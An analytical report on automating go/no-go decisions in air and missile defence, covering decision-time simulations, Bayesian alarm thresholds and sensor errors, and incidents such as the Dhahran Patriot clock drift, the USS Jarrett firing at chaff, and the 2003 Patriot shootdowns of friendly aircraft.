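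*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) divides the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to checking whether the attack on it worked, into 17 steps that require a decision. The study simulated three Chinese threats, one at a time. The defenders had 58.65 minutes against a drone detected by a long-range warning radar, 9.72 minutes against a DF-21D missile, and 1.51 minutes against a DF-17 hypersonic missile detected by an Aegis ship.

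No open data existed on how long each step takes, so the team estimated the times from the threats' flight times. They assumed that people working without automation would need exactly the drone's flight time, and divided it equally among the steps, which gave 3.45 minutes each. For full automation, they divided the DF-17's flight time in the same way, which gave about 5 seconds per step. They took the values in between from an assumed curve. The times varied by up to 10 per cent in each of the 1,000 runs per scenario.

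People alone stopped the drone in every run. For the DF-21D, the team first set each step's level of automation by how dangerous a mistake would be, leaving more of the risky steps to people. The defence failed in all 1,000 runs because the missile arrived while the operators were still choosing how to attack it. When the team increased the automation of six steps, the defence succeeded every time. Full automation stopped the DF-17 in 83.5 per cent of runs.

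These percentages are of little use for judging real missile defence. Jones and colleagues assumed that the sensors always detected the threat and the interceptor always destroyed it, so a run could fail only by taking too long. They had also derived the step times from the time available. Their finding that success against the DF-17 required a time saving of about 97 per cent follows almost directly from dividing 1.51 minutes by 58.65. They also found that the "observe" phase had the largest effect on total time, but that phase contains seven of the 17 equally long steps.

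The DF-21D scenario is more informative because five of the six steps that the team had to automate were the ones they had rated riskiest, including checking whether friendly forces were in danger and choosing the attack. Jones and colleagues conclude that defenders probably need to tolerate more risk to respond in time. In their model, at least, automating only routine work and leaving the dangerous decisions to people could not save enough time.

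*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a later project at the school, matched AI methods to 28 functions of the kill chain. It does not provide the missing decision times.

### Many missiles at once

An attacker can use up a crew's time by launching many missiles at once (a saturation attack). In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan says one of the original reasons for Aegis was the Soviet threat of large missile raids on American carrier groups. He adds that today's challenge is supersonic sea-skimming missiles, so a crew may now face a large raid of these faster missiles.

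The number of missiles matters even when they are slow. If several subsonic missiles cross the horizon together, an officer has 62 seconds under the budget above to deal with all of them. An officer who approves the response to each one separately can handle six at 10 seconds each, or four at 15. Even at 10 seconds each, there would be no time for a seventh, although the officer could easily have handled any one of the seven alone. A computer can apply a simple rule to all of them in a fraction of a second.

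Crews can avoid part of this problem by approving targets in groups or dividing the sky among several officers. Group approval is quicker because the officer examines each track less closely, which also reduces the protection that approval was meant to provide.

Rules are also more consistent than people. Two officers may judge the same track differently, and one officer may judge it differently at the start and end of a watch. A fixed rule applies the same limits to the hundredth track as to the first, but it also repeats the same mistake whenever the same input returns.

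Unlike people, a rule does not get tired during a long watch, but the postgraduate simulations leave this advantage out. Andrews and colleagues simulated ten hours of operation but drew their officer's delays from the same range in the last hour as in the first. A tired officer would probably be slower than their results suggest.

### Alerts that only send people to shelter

Israel's Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch, uses similar radar data to decide when to tell people to take shelter, a much less dangerous "go" decision than firing a weapon. It divides the country into small alert areas called polygons. According to Breaking Defense (2025), it issues an alert when a projectile appears to be heading for a polygon, probably after detection by the same radars that support Israel's air defences. This is Beirut's *In Israel, an Alert System Upgraded with Every New War*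 describes how the Home Front Command receives predictions for each missile.

The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* reports that civilians have between 15 and 90 seconds to reach shelter. A 15-second approval would use up the whole warning in the places nearest the launch site. People would also find it hard to handle the rockets one at a time, since the Israeli military estimated that its enemies fired about 12,200 in the first six months of the war that began in October 2023.

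A simple calculation shows why an alert needs less evidence than a missile launch. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or when

p > C/(B + C).

If a correct alert does 999 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the Home Front Command should sound an alert whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.1 per cent. If a wrong missile launch would do as much harm as a correct one would prevent, the threshold is 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that when an error would do relatively little harm, the computer can give a go earlier, without waiting for further radar measurements to make it nearly certain.

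A mistaken alert is still disruptive. Israel Hayom (2019) reports that people must stay in shelter for 10 minutes, and that repeated alerts over large areas would interrupt hospitals and military industries. In 1991 the whole country was one alert area, so every Iraqi Scud launch set off sirens nationwide. By 2019 the Home Front Command was using 1,700 areas. If ten million people were spread evenly among them, a needless alert in one area would take up about 1,000 hours of people's time, compared with about 1.7 million for a nationwide alert.

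Needless alerts can also make later ones less useful. Lieutenant Colonel Shlomi Maman, then head of the Home Front Command's alert branch, told reporters that if alerts covered too wide an area, people would lose confidence in them and "stop listening," according to The Algemeiner. In the formula, B falls if people stop going to shelter, so the Home Front Command should demand better evidence before it sounds an alert.

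Giving people more time can conflict with warning only those in danger. The Home Front Command now issues preliminary alerts before the sirens. Israel Today reports that for launches from Lebanon, these add several seconds of warning at the border and about a minute elsewhere in the north. Ynet reports that new alert zones were later introduced to spare residents early warnings that were irrelevant to where they lived. The zones take account of predicted impact areas and falling interceptor debris. The Home Front Command, which operates the system, predicted that they would "significantly reduce false alerts".

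A missing alert can do far more harm than a needless one. The Jerusalem Post's *Home Front Command implements new warning system for Israeli residents* reports that in June 2025 a technical malfunction stopped an advance warning before an Iranian missile attack that killed two people and wounded more than 20. A warning might not have saved them, but people who expect an alert may take silence as a sign of safety, and they have no way of knowing that the system has failed.

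### When a faster decision does not help

The postgraduate simulations are good evidence against treating speed as valuable in itself. People working without automation stopped the drone in every run, so automating the decisions would have saved almost an hour without stopping any more drones. With no human in the loop, the average response took 4.5 seconds in the light attack and 10.3 in the heavy one, because the missiles had to wait for the ship's electronic equipment. That wait added more time than a 4-second veto would have. In the model with guns and missiles, the average response took 46 seconds even without human delay, more than three times the limit.

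Real ships have similar bottlenecks. A newer version of the Ship Self-Defense System has four radars for tracking targets and illuminating them for its Sea Sparrow missiles. If each radar has to stay on one target until the missile reaches it, a fifth target must wait for a free radar, however quickly the computer decides to engage it.

Defenders can also gain time by detecting the missile earlier. In the time budget for the supersonic missile, a 15-second approval was 3 seconds too long. Raising the antenna from 20 to 30 metres would extend the horizon by about 4 kilometres and add 4.6 seconds, which is enough for that approval. An airborne sensor can add much more time. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, describes a US Navy network in which an aircraft detects a missile beyond the ship's horizon and relays the data, so that the ship can fire before its own radar detects the target.

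Faster tracking has the same effect. Prengaman and colleagues explain that a rotating radar takes several seconds per sweep, and a fast missile travels far in that time. The Ship Self-Defense System therefore automatically assigns a fire-control radar, which measures the target much more often, to a track that needs confirming. If this cut detection and tracking from 8 seconds to 5, there would also be enough time for the 15-second approval. Automating the earlier steps can thus give an officer more time to decide.

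Checking can use up the time that automation saves. If a computer recommends a target in 1 second and an officer spends 10 seconds verifying it, the decision takes 11 seconds, which may be hardly less than an unaided officer would need. The officer can save those 10 seconds by accepting the recommendation unchecked, but then the approval adds little protection.

The Ship Self-Defense System lets officers make a similar trade-off within the rule itself. It gives each track a quality score based on the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind, so false tracks are ten times as frequent at a score one point lower. Officers can set the response to "Normal", or to "Sensitive", which lets the system act on a lower score. The sensitive setting saves time because the radar needs fewer confirming measurements, but it raises the chance of firing at a target that isn't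 there.

A crew can fail for reasons other than a lack of time. In 1987, two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed nearly a fifth of its crew. The naval blog Station HYPO presents the attack as a warning that even a capable crew may fail to respond to the speed of missile combat, but it also describes an hour of confusing and threatening behaviour beforehand. An automatic rule might have reacted faster once the missiles were in the air. During the preceding hour, however, the crew had to work out what the behaviour meant, and a faster decision would have helped only if it was also right.

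## How often is a rule wrong on the inputs it was designed for?

A go/no-go rule produces errors even on the kinds of input its designers expected, because harmless and hostile aircraft can look alike on radar. A false positive (wrong go) is a go when there is no threat, and a false negative (wrong no-go) is a no-go, or no output, when there is one. Unless designers find better evidence, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

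The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which monitors American and Canadian airspace, faced this choice in February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed both countries. In Government Executive (2023), its commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained that radars use "velocity gates" to filter out slow-moving clutter. FlightGlobal adds that size and altitude filters stop wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts. NORAD adjusted the gates and began to report objects that the old settings had filtered out. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, a record of Canadian parliamentary debates, a NORAD general accepted that a lower filter risked more false contacts, such as birds or windblown dust.

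### The same rule in peace and in war

Two error rates describe a rule of this kind. Let s be the share of hostile tracks that it flags, and f the share of harmless tracks that it flags. Neither rate tells an officer how likely a particular go is to be right, because that also depends on the base rate p, the share of all tracks that are hostile. Bayes' theorem combines the three:

P(hostile | go) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

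Suppose a rule flags 99 per cent of attacks and 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks. These rates and the other numbers in the calculations below are hypothetical.

The rule flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, so the share of its go decisions that are right depends on how common hostile tracks are. In peacetime, perhaps 1 track in 100,000 is hostile. Out of 10 million tracks, the rule would then flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its go decisions would be right. A crew that left the rule in automatic mode would fire at about 100 harmless tracks for every attacker. In a war in which 1 track in 10 is hostile, 10,000 tracks would include 1,000 attackers. The rule would flag 990 of them and 9 of the 9,000 harmless tracks, so about 99 per cent of its go decisions would be right, and the crew would fire at about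 110 attackers for every harmless track.

A rule that catches 99 per cent of attacks can still give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Assuming that 99 per cent of its alarms are real is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and found that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is what limits its performance. The same is true of the peacetime rule, where raising s from 99 to 100 per cent would add one correct go per 10 million tracks, while halving f would remove about 5,000 wrong ones. For nuclear early warning, the base rate is so low that every alarm of an attack so far has been false.

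The share of gos that are right depends on the base rate of hostile tracks among those that reach the rule, and a crew can raise that rate. Suppose the crew first sets aside every track that matches a civil flight plan, and this removes 99 per cent of the harmless tracks and none of the hostile ones. About 1 in 1,000 of the remaining tracks is then hostile, and about half of the gos are right. This assumes that the remaining harmless tracks trigger the rule no more often than the removed ones would, which is optimistic, since an aircraft without a flight plan may also fly in unusual ways.

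The base rate of hostile aircraft can be low even in wartime. A force that controls the air may have far more friendly aircraft overhead than hostile ones, so its crews would be wrong to trust a go merely because the country is at war.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a computer gives each track a threat score. Harmless tracks average 20 points and hostile ones 74, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what happens as an officer raises the score needed for a go.

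| Score needed for a go | Harmless tracks flagged, per million | Attacks missed | Gos that are right, 1 in 100,000 hostile | Gos that are right, 1 in 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6,210 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 51 | 968 | 1.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 60 | 32 | 8% | 22% | Over 99.9% |
| 68 | 0.8 | 27% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A threshold of 51 gives almost the same error rates as the rule in the previous example. Raising it to 68 makes a "go" in peacetime fairly trustworthy, but the rule then misses more than a quarter of attacks.

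The best setting depends on the costs of the two errors as well as on the base rate. As with the Israeli sirens, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real threat exceeds C/(B + C), where B is now the benefit of a correct go and C the cost of a wrong one. Let L be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more likely the evidence is if the track is hostile than if it is harmless. By Bayes' theorem, the condition becomes

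L > (C/B) × (1 − p)/p.

If B and C are equal, L must exceed 9 in the war, when 1 track in 10 is hostile, and 99,999 in peacetime, when 1 in 100,000 is. The officer should therefore demand evidence about 11,000 times as strong in peacetime. In the scoring example, the best threshold is about 51 in the war and 68 in peacetime.

If missing an attack would do 100 times as much harm as firing at a harmless track, the best peacetime threshold falls to about 60. More than three-quarters of the "go" outputs would then be wrong, but the officer would still be right to act on them. People have to judge whether a missed attack really is 100 times as bad as shooting down an airliner, because this can't be calculated.

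The peacetime rows also depend heavily on the assumption that harmless tracks' scores follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, fewer than one harmless track in a million scores above 68, but real ones may produce extreme scores more often, such as when a bird or a balloon causes a misleading radar reading. Even a small excess of such tracks would outnumber the few real attacks.

### Asking a second sensor

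A designer can make a peacetime go more likely to be correct, without raising the threshold, by requiring a second sensor to flag the same track. If both sensors have the original error rates and their errors are independent, both will flag a hostile track with probability 0.99², or about 98 per cent, and a harmless one with probability 0.001², or one in a million. Among 10 million peacetime tracks, only about 10 harmless ones would trigger a go.

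Independence is a strong assumption, because one fault can make several supposedly independent checks fail together. This is called a common-cause failure. Two radars may both register a flock of birds as an aircraft, or a ship may "confirm" a track that it received over a data link from the ship that first reported it. Suppose a shared fault makes both sensors misclassify the same 0.01 per cent of harmless tracks, or about 1,000 of the 10 million.

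| Check used in peacetime | Hostile tracks flagged, out of 100 | Harmless tracks flagged, out of 10 million | Gos that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 98 | 1,010 | 9% |

The shared fault causes about 99 per cent of the wrong gos that pass the double check. It accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's false positives, so someone testing one sensor at a time could easily miss its importance. Even if the sensors made no independent false positives, the share of correct gos would stay at about 9 per cent. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would not help either, but halving how often the shared fault occurs would raise the share to about 16 per cent.

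Requiring agreement also makes the rule miss more attacks. Of the 1,000 attackers in the wartime example, one sensor misses 10, but the two-sensor rule misses about 20. The crew could instead allow a go when either sensor flags a track. The rule would then miss only about 1 attack in 10,000, but it would also flag 18 of the 9,000 harmless tracks instead of 9. The lower miss rate also depends on the sensors failing independently, and the improvement disappears if a drone flies too low for both of them.

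### Drones over Langley

Wrong no-gos are harder to count than wrong gos, because a threat that nobody detects may leave no record unless it does damage. In Military Times' *US countered drone threat over ‘strategic’ installation in early hours* (2026), General Gregory Guillot, VanHerck's successor at NORAD, says that American forces now defeat about a quarter of the drones they detect over bases, compared with almost none a year earlier. The figure leaves out drones that no sensor detected, and Guillot suggests that better detection may explain part of the recent rise in reported intrusions. The figure also does not separate cases where a crew failed to recognise a detected drone as a threat from cases where people recognised the threat but lacked the authority to act.

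The main problem at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where drones appeared repeatedly in December 2023, was authority. In The War Zone's *Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks*, a base spokesperson says the drones were first observed on the evening of 6 December, varied in number and size, and did not appear to show hostile intent. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) puts the flights at 17 consecutive nights. The Hill's *Pentagon confirms ‘incursions’ of unauthorized drones over Air Force base* gives officials' estimates of a dozen or more drones, about 20 feet long, at 3,000 to 4,000 feet. The base detected the drones, but officials did not know who was flying them. The Hill reports that officials held fire because federal law barred them from shooting down drones near bases unless the drones posed an imminent threat.

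According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), every American installation keeps the right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The drones at Langley had shown neither, so Gopalaswamy and Dant overstate only slightly when they write that nobody held the authority to act.

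Section 130i, a law, gives wider powers against drones to facilities that serve any of nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence and missile defence. Guillot told Congress that only about half of bases are covered, DefenseScoop reports. A covered base also needs approval for its counter-drone equipment, and since 2020 Pentagon policy has required officials to buy and test the equipment before applying. The Inspector General found more than 20 policy documents on the subject, some of which contradicted one another. NORAD could not make up for these limits. In The War Zone's *Here’s What NORAD’s Commander Just Told Us*, Guillot says NORAD was responsible for countering drones only in "an attack of national consequence".

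Whether the no-go at Langley was wrong depends on what counts as a threat. If a go required an imminent attack, the no-go was correct, because no attack followed. It was a false negative only if spying on a base is itself a threat, a view the Pentagon has since adopted. Fletcher (2026), in *US base commanders to have more say in defeating drone intrusions*, describes guidance that classes every unauthorised drone flight near a base as a surveillance threat and lets commanders act beyond the fence. This in effect lowers the threshold, which should reduce wrong no-gos but allow more wrong gos.

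A wrong "go" decision followed within weeks, in February 2026. Border personnel, not a base commander, used a military laser at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, against what they took for drug cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

### The strike on Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. Early military statements suggested that the defences had mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* then reported an initial military assessment that the drone had flown too low to be detected.

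Army investigators later found instead that the base had failed to identify the attacking drone. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), the base's radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south at about 5:31 a.m., but nobody assessed it as a threat. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the friendly drone as it landed. The explosion came four minutes later. Crew members told investigators they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. The radars did not classify objects, so the crew had to tell drones from birds themselves. Investigators also cited exhaustion on the night shift.

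A correct identification would not have guaranteed an interception, but the crew could still have told people to take cover. The base had electronic equipment to disable or divert drones but nothing that could shoot them down, and Army Central had refused its request for a system that could four months earlier. Authority was a secondary problem, because an enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

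An automatic alarm for every unidentified object approaching the base might have given people most of those four minutes to reach shelter. But because the radar could not distinguish birds from drones, the alarm might also have gone off so often that people stopped responding. About 90 minutes before the strike that morning, an intelligence report warned that militias were openly discussing an attack on American forces in the area. In Bayes' terms, the report raised the base rate, so weaker evidence should have been enough to sound the alarm, even if that meant more false alarms. A fixed rule would have reflected the report only if somebody had changed its threshold or included the warning level in its condition.

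### The strike on Port Shuaiba

Air defences failed to detect the Iranian drone that struck an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The attack killed six soldiers and wounded 35. The Army has not released its investigation, but news organisations obtained a heavily redacted copy in December 2026. KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News story, reports that investigators found neither radar nor any other defence had picked up the drone, and that people at the port heard no alarm before it hit. The investigators' report assigns no blame.

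The reason for the miss is less clear. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* cites an American official who identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed. Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) reports, citing the Washington Post, that the drone dived vertically onto the building and that military briefers told bereaved families its technology was "undetectable" at the time. Soldiers' sworn statements suggest a simpler weakness. According to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*, several said they had unsuccessfully requested a counter-drone system before the strike, and one said the Army had called it "not a priority" for the site. The only American air defence nearby was a Patriot system more than 10 miles away, poorly suited to shooting down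 such drones.

If no sensor had produced a track, the go/no-go rule would have had nothing to examine, and lowering its threshold could not have helped. Less strict radar filtering might have helped if the radar received an echo and discarded it, but the published findings do not establish that it did.

The scale of the attack made some misses likely. Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes the Army as saying that the defenders intercepted most of them. A system that missed just 1 per cent of 2,000 drones would let 20 through.

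The soldiers went to their bunkers when an alarm sounded at 7 a.m. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that a loudspeaker announced "all clear" at about 9:38, and that the drone struck about 20 minutes later, after people had taken off their helmets and returned to work.

The more reliably a radar detects drones, the stronger the evidence an empty screen provides that none is approaching. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a drone is approaching, and the radar reports nothing. If the radar detects 99 per cent of such drones, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and leaving the bunker is reasonable. If it detects only half of them, the chance is still about 5 per cent. If it cannot detect that type of drone at all, the chance remains 10 per cent, however long the screen stays empty.

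## What happens when air defence meets an input nobody foresaw?

A go/no-go rule returns an output even in situations its designers never considered, because it does not check whether their assumptions still hold. A track gets a go or a no-go whether it comes from a missile, a landing fighter or radio interference.

Engineers can estimate how often a rule confuses airliners with missiles by collecting radar tracks of both and counting the mistakes. They cannot do this for inputs that nobody thought to collect. They can add plausibility checks, such as rejecting any track faster than every known missile, but somebody has to think of each check in advance. A fighter descending at an ordinary speed would pass that check, and so would a track whose timing is wrong by a third of a second.

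### Kinds of unforeseen input

A harmless object can fit a rule's threat pattern even when every value in its track is accurate, because the rule's conditions cover more objects than its designers had in mind. For example, a fighter descending towards its base may approach a nearby radar much as a missile would.

An instrument that was accurate when the crew switched it on can drift, gradually losing accuracy without any single reading looking wrong. Unlike random errors, drift does not average out as the radar takes more measurements, so it can keep a track on the wrong side of a rule's limit.

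Data can be missing or corrupt. An aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers IFF queries, may lose power, or interference may create a track for an object that doesn't exist. Missing data does the most harm when the rule treats it as evidence, for example when a transponder's failure to reply makes an aircraft look more hostile.

An enemy can also shape the input. Attackers might send a drone along an airliner's route to get a no-go, or launch cheap decoys to trigger repeated go decisions and exhaust the defenders' interceptors. A low error rate gives little protection against this. If a rule misjudges one flight path in a million, ordinary traffic will seldom follow that path, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every time.

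One track can combine several of these problems. In 2003, a British Tornado matched the profile of a missile partly because its transponder sent no signal.

### A slow clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way one battery's computer converted the time.

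Patriot's designers expected it to be used in Europe, against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected crews to move often to avoid detection, so a battery would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the army put batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. Alpha Battery, protecting Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

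Patriot confirmed that an object was a Scud by predicting where it would go. The radar first searched its whole beam for objects with the characteristics of a Scud. When it detected one, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, a small region of sky where the object should appear next. The system then processed only what lay inside the gate and ignored anything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, Patriot treated it as a Scud and could engage it when it was within range.

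The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits. If it cut one tenth off after 23 binary places, it would use

838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046,

which is too small by about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks, so the accumulated error would be

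3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO gives only the accumulated errors, but its figure of 0.3433 seconds for 100 hours agrees with this calculation. The last column of the table scales an Israeli measurement, a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, in proportion to time. The other columns are GAO's.

| Time since start-up | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
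|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 120% |
| 72 hours | 0.2472 s | 494 m | 180% |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

A correctly placed gate is centred on the Scud, so a shift of half the gate's width puts the missile at the edge, beyond which Patriot could not track it. On these figures, Alpha Battery had lost the ability to stop a Scud after about 20 hours and had been unable to stop one for more than three days.

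The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres instead of 687. Either shift is several times what the gate could tolerate.

A slow clock does not by itself make a prediction wrong. If the computer had converted the times of the last detection and the next search with the same error, subtracting one from the other would have removed nearly all of it. GAO's figures imply that the accumulated error did affect the prediction, but its report does not explain how.

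The rule worked as designed, since the Scud was outside the calculated gate. The calculated time was wrong, and the crew had let the error grow by leaving the system on. Restarting Patriot reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Even at 90 seconds, a restart every 8 hours would have taken up about 0.3 per cent of the battery's time.

The crew did not know that they needed to restart the system. The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, had received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. The data showed that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours, which implied a shift of 50 per cent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not work this out. They assumed that the Israelis' long running times were unusual. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, at about the time Alpha Battery's long run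 began, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Israelis had found the fault because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to use them because they feared causing a shutdown. That worry was understandable in a war, but it left the American units with no recordings in which anyone could have noticed the drift.

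An operator with the same display probably could not have done better. The system had no track of the Scud for anyone to approve or veto, so the screen looked the same as it would have if the sky were empty. The officials in Huntsville had the best chance of preventing the failure, because they had the measurement and only needed to multiply it.

The new software compensated for the timing error, and the Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. With that test, long running times became part of the conditions the system was designed to handle.

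### A gun that fired at a decoy

Also on 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, gunfire from the American frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri had launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that gives a missile's radar a false target. The Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck his ship, which was two to three miles away. All but one bounced off, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth but hurt nobody.

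The accounts differ on when this happened. The Department of Defense places it during an Iraqi attack with a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the Silkworm attack at about 4:52 a.m. and reports that the Jarrett's gun did not fire then, because the missile was out of range. In this version, the accident happened in the afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

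The U.S. Navy's history of the campaign describes the Silkworm attack but not the gunfire, so it does not settle the matter. The War Zone's version is more specific about which ships were present and explains why the gun did not fire in the morning. If that version is right, there was no missile when the Jarrett fired, and a lookout's mistake about smoke led to a decoy, which led to a burst of gunfire at a friendly ship.

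It is also unclear what went wrong inside the gun. The earlier Pentagon version, *Friendly Fire Incident Descriptions*, attributes the burst to an "anomaly", and the later one states that the system "malfunctioned", but neither identifies a fault. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind, so a rule that requires a high closing speed should reject it. The gun may have mismeasured the cloud, or it may have had no fault at all, and the chaff met the rule's conditions in some way its designers had not considered.

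An account that says a weapon "malfunctioned" may be wrong, as a later accident shows. In 1996, a Japanese warship's Phalanx gun shot down an American navy aircraft during an exercise. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that people first blamed a mechanical failure and only later found that human error was the cause.

Chaff is designed to mislead radar, but here chaff from a friendly ship misled a friendly gun. The Missouri itself carried both Phalanx guns and chaff, so the navy knew that the two would operate close together.

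The clearest failure in the public accounts is that the Jarrett's gun was set to fire by itself with a friendly ship beyond the target. A rule that examines only the target can classify it correctly and still give a harmful "go" decision, because the rounds continue past the target.

A person who had to approve the burst might have recognised the chaff, especially if the Missouri had announced it. But according to The War Zone, the crew had just heard a missile warning. With only seconds to decide, some officers would have fired too.

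The crew of the USS Stark had faced the opposite problem in 1987, when an Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept the Phalanx in manual mode so that it would not fire at friendly aircraft or ships in the crowded Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reports that industry sources questioned this reasoning, and that the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew was still switching the gun to automatic when the first missile exploded. The Jarrett accident four years later makes his fear of a wrong go look reasonable, but manual mode meant that his crew had to change the setting in the last few seconds.

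The navy has since fitted Phalanx with infrared and electro-optical cameras, which let the crew identify a target by sight. The War Zone dates this upgrade to after the 1996 accident and does not connect it with the Jarrett. A camera can prevent such a mistake only if somebody looks at the picture before the gun fires, which automatic mode does not require.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Early on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. In April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

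Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The system had no air defence role, though crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and the board counts eight successful interceptions and one probable success.

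The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the fratricide rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches 2 out of 11. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The error rate per track was even lower, because the board estimates that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny rate of wrong "go" decisions made nearly one engagement in five wrong.

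The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. The inquiry took 12 months, which the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes partly to difficulty in getting American technical data in a usable format.

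The sequence began when the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them when it started its descent towards the base. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The RAF board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have excluded more friendly aircraft, but would also have missed any missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

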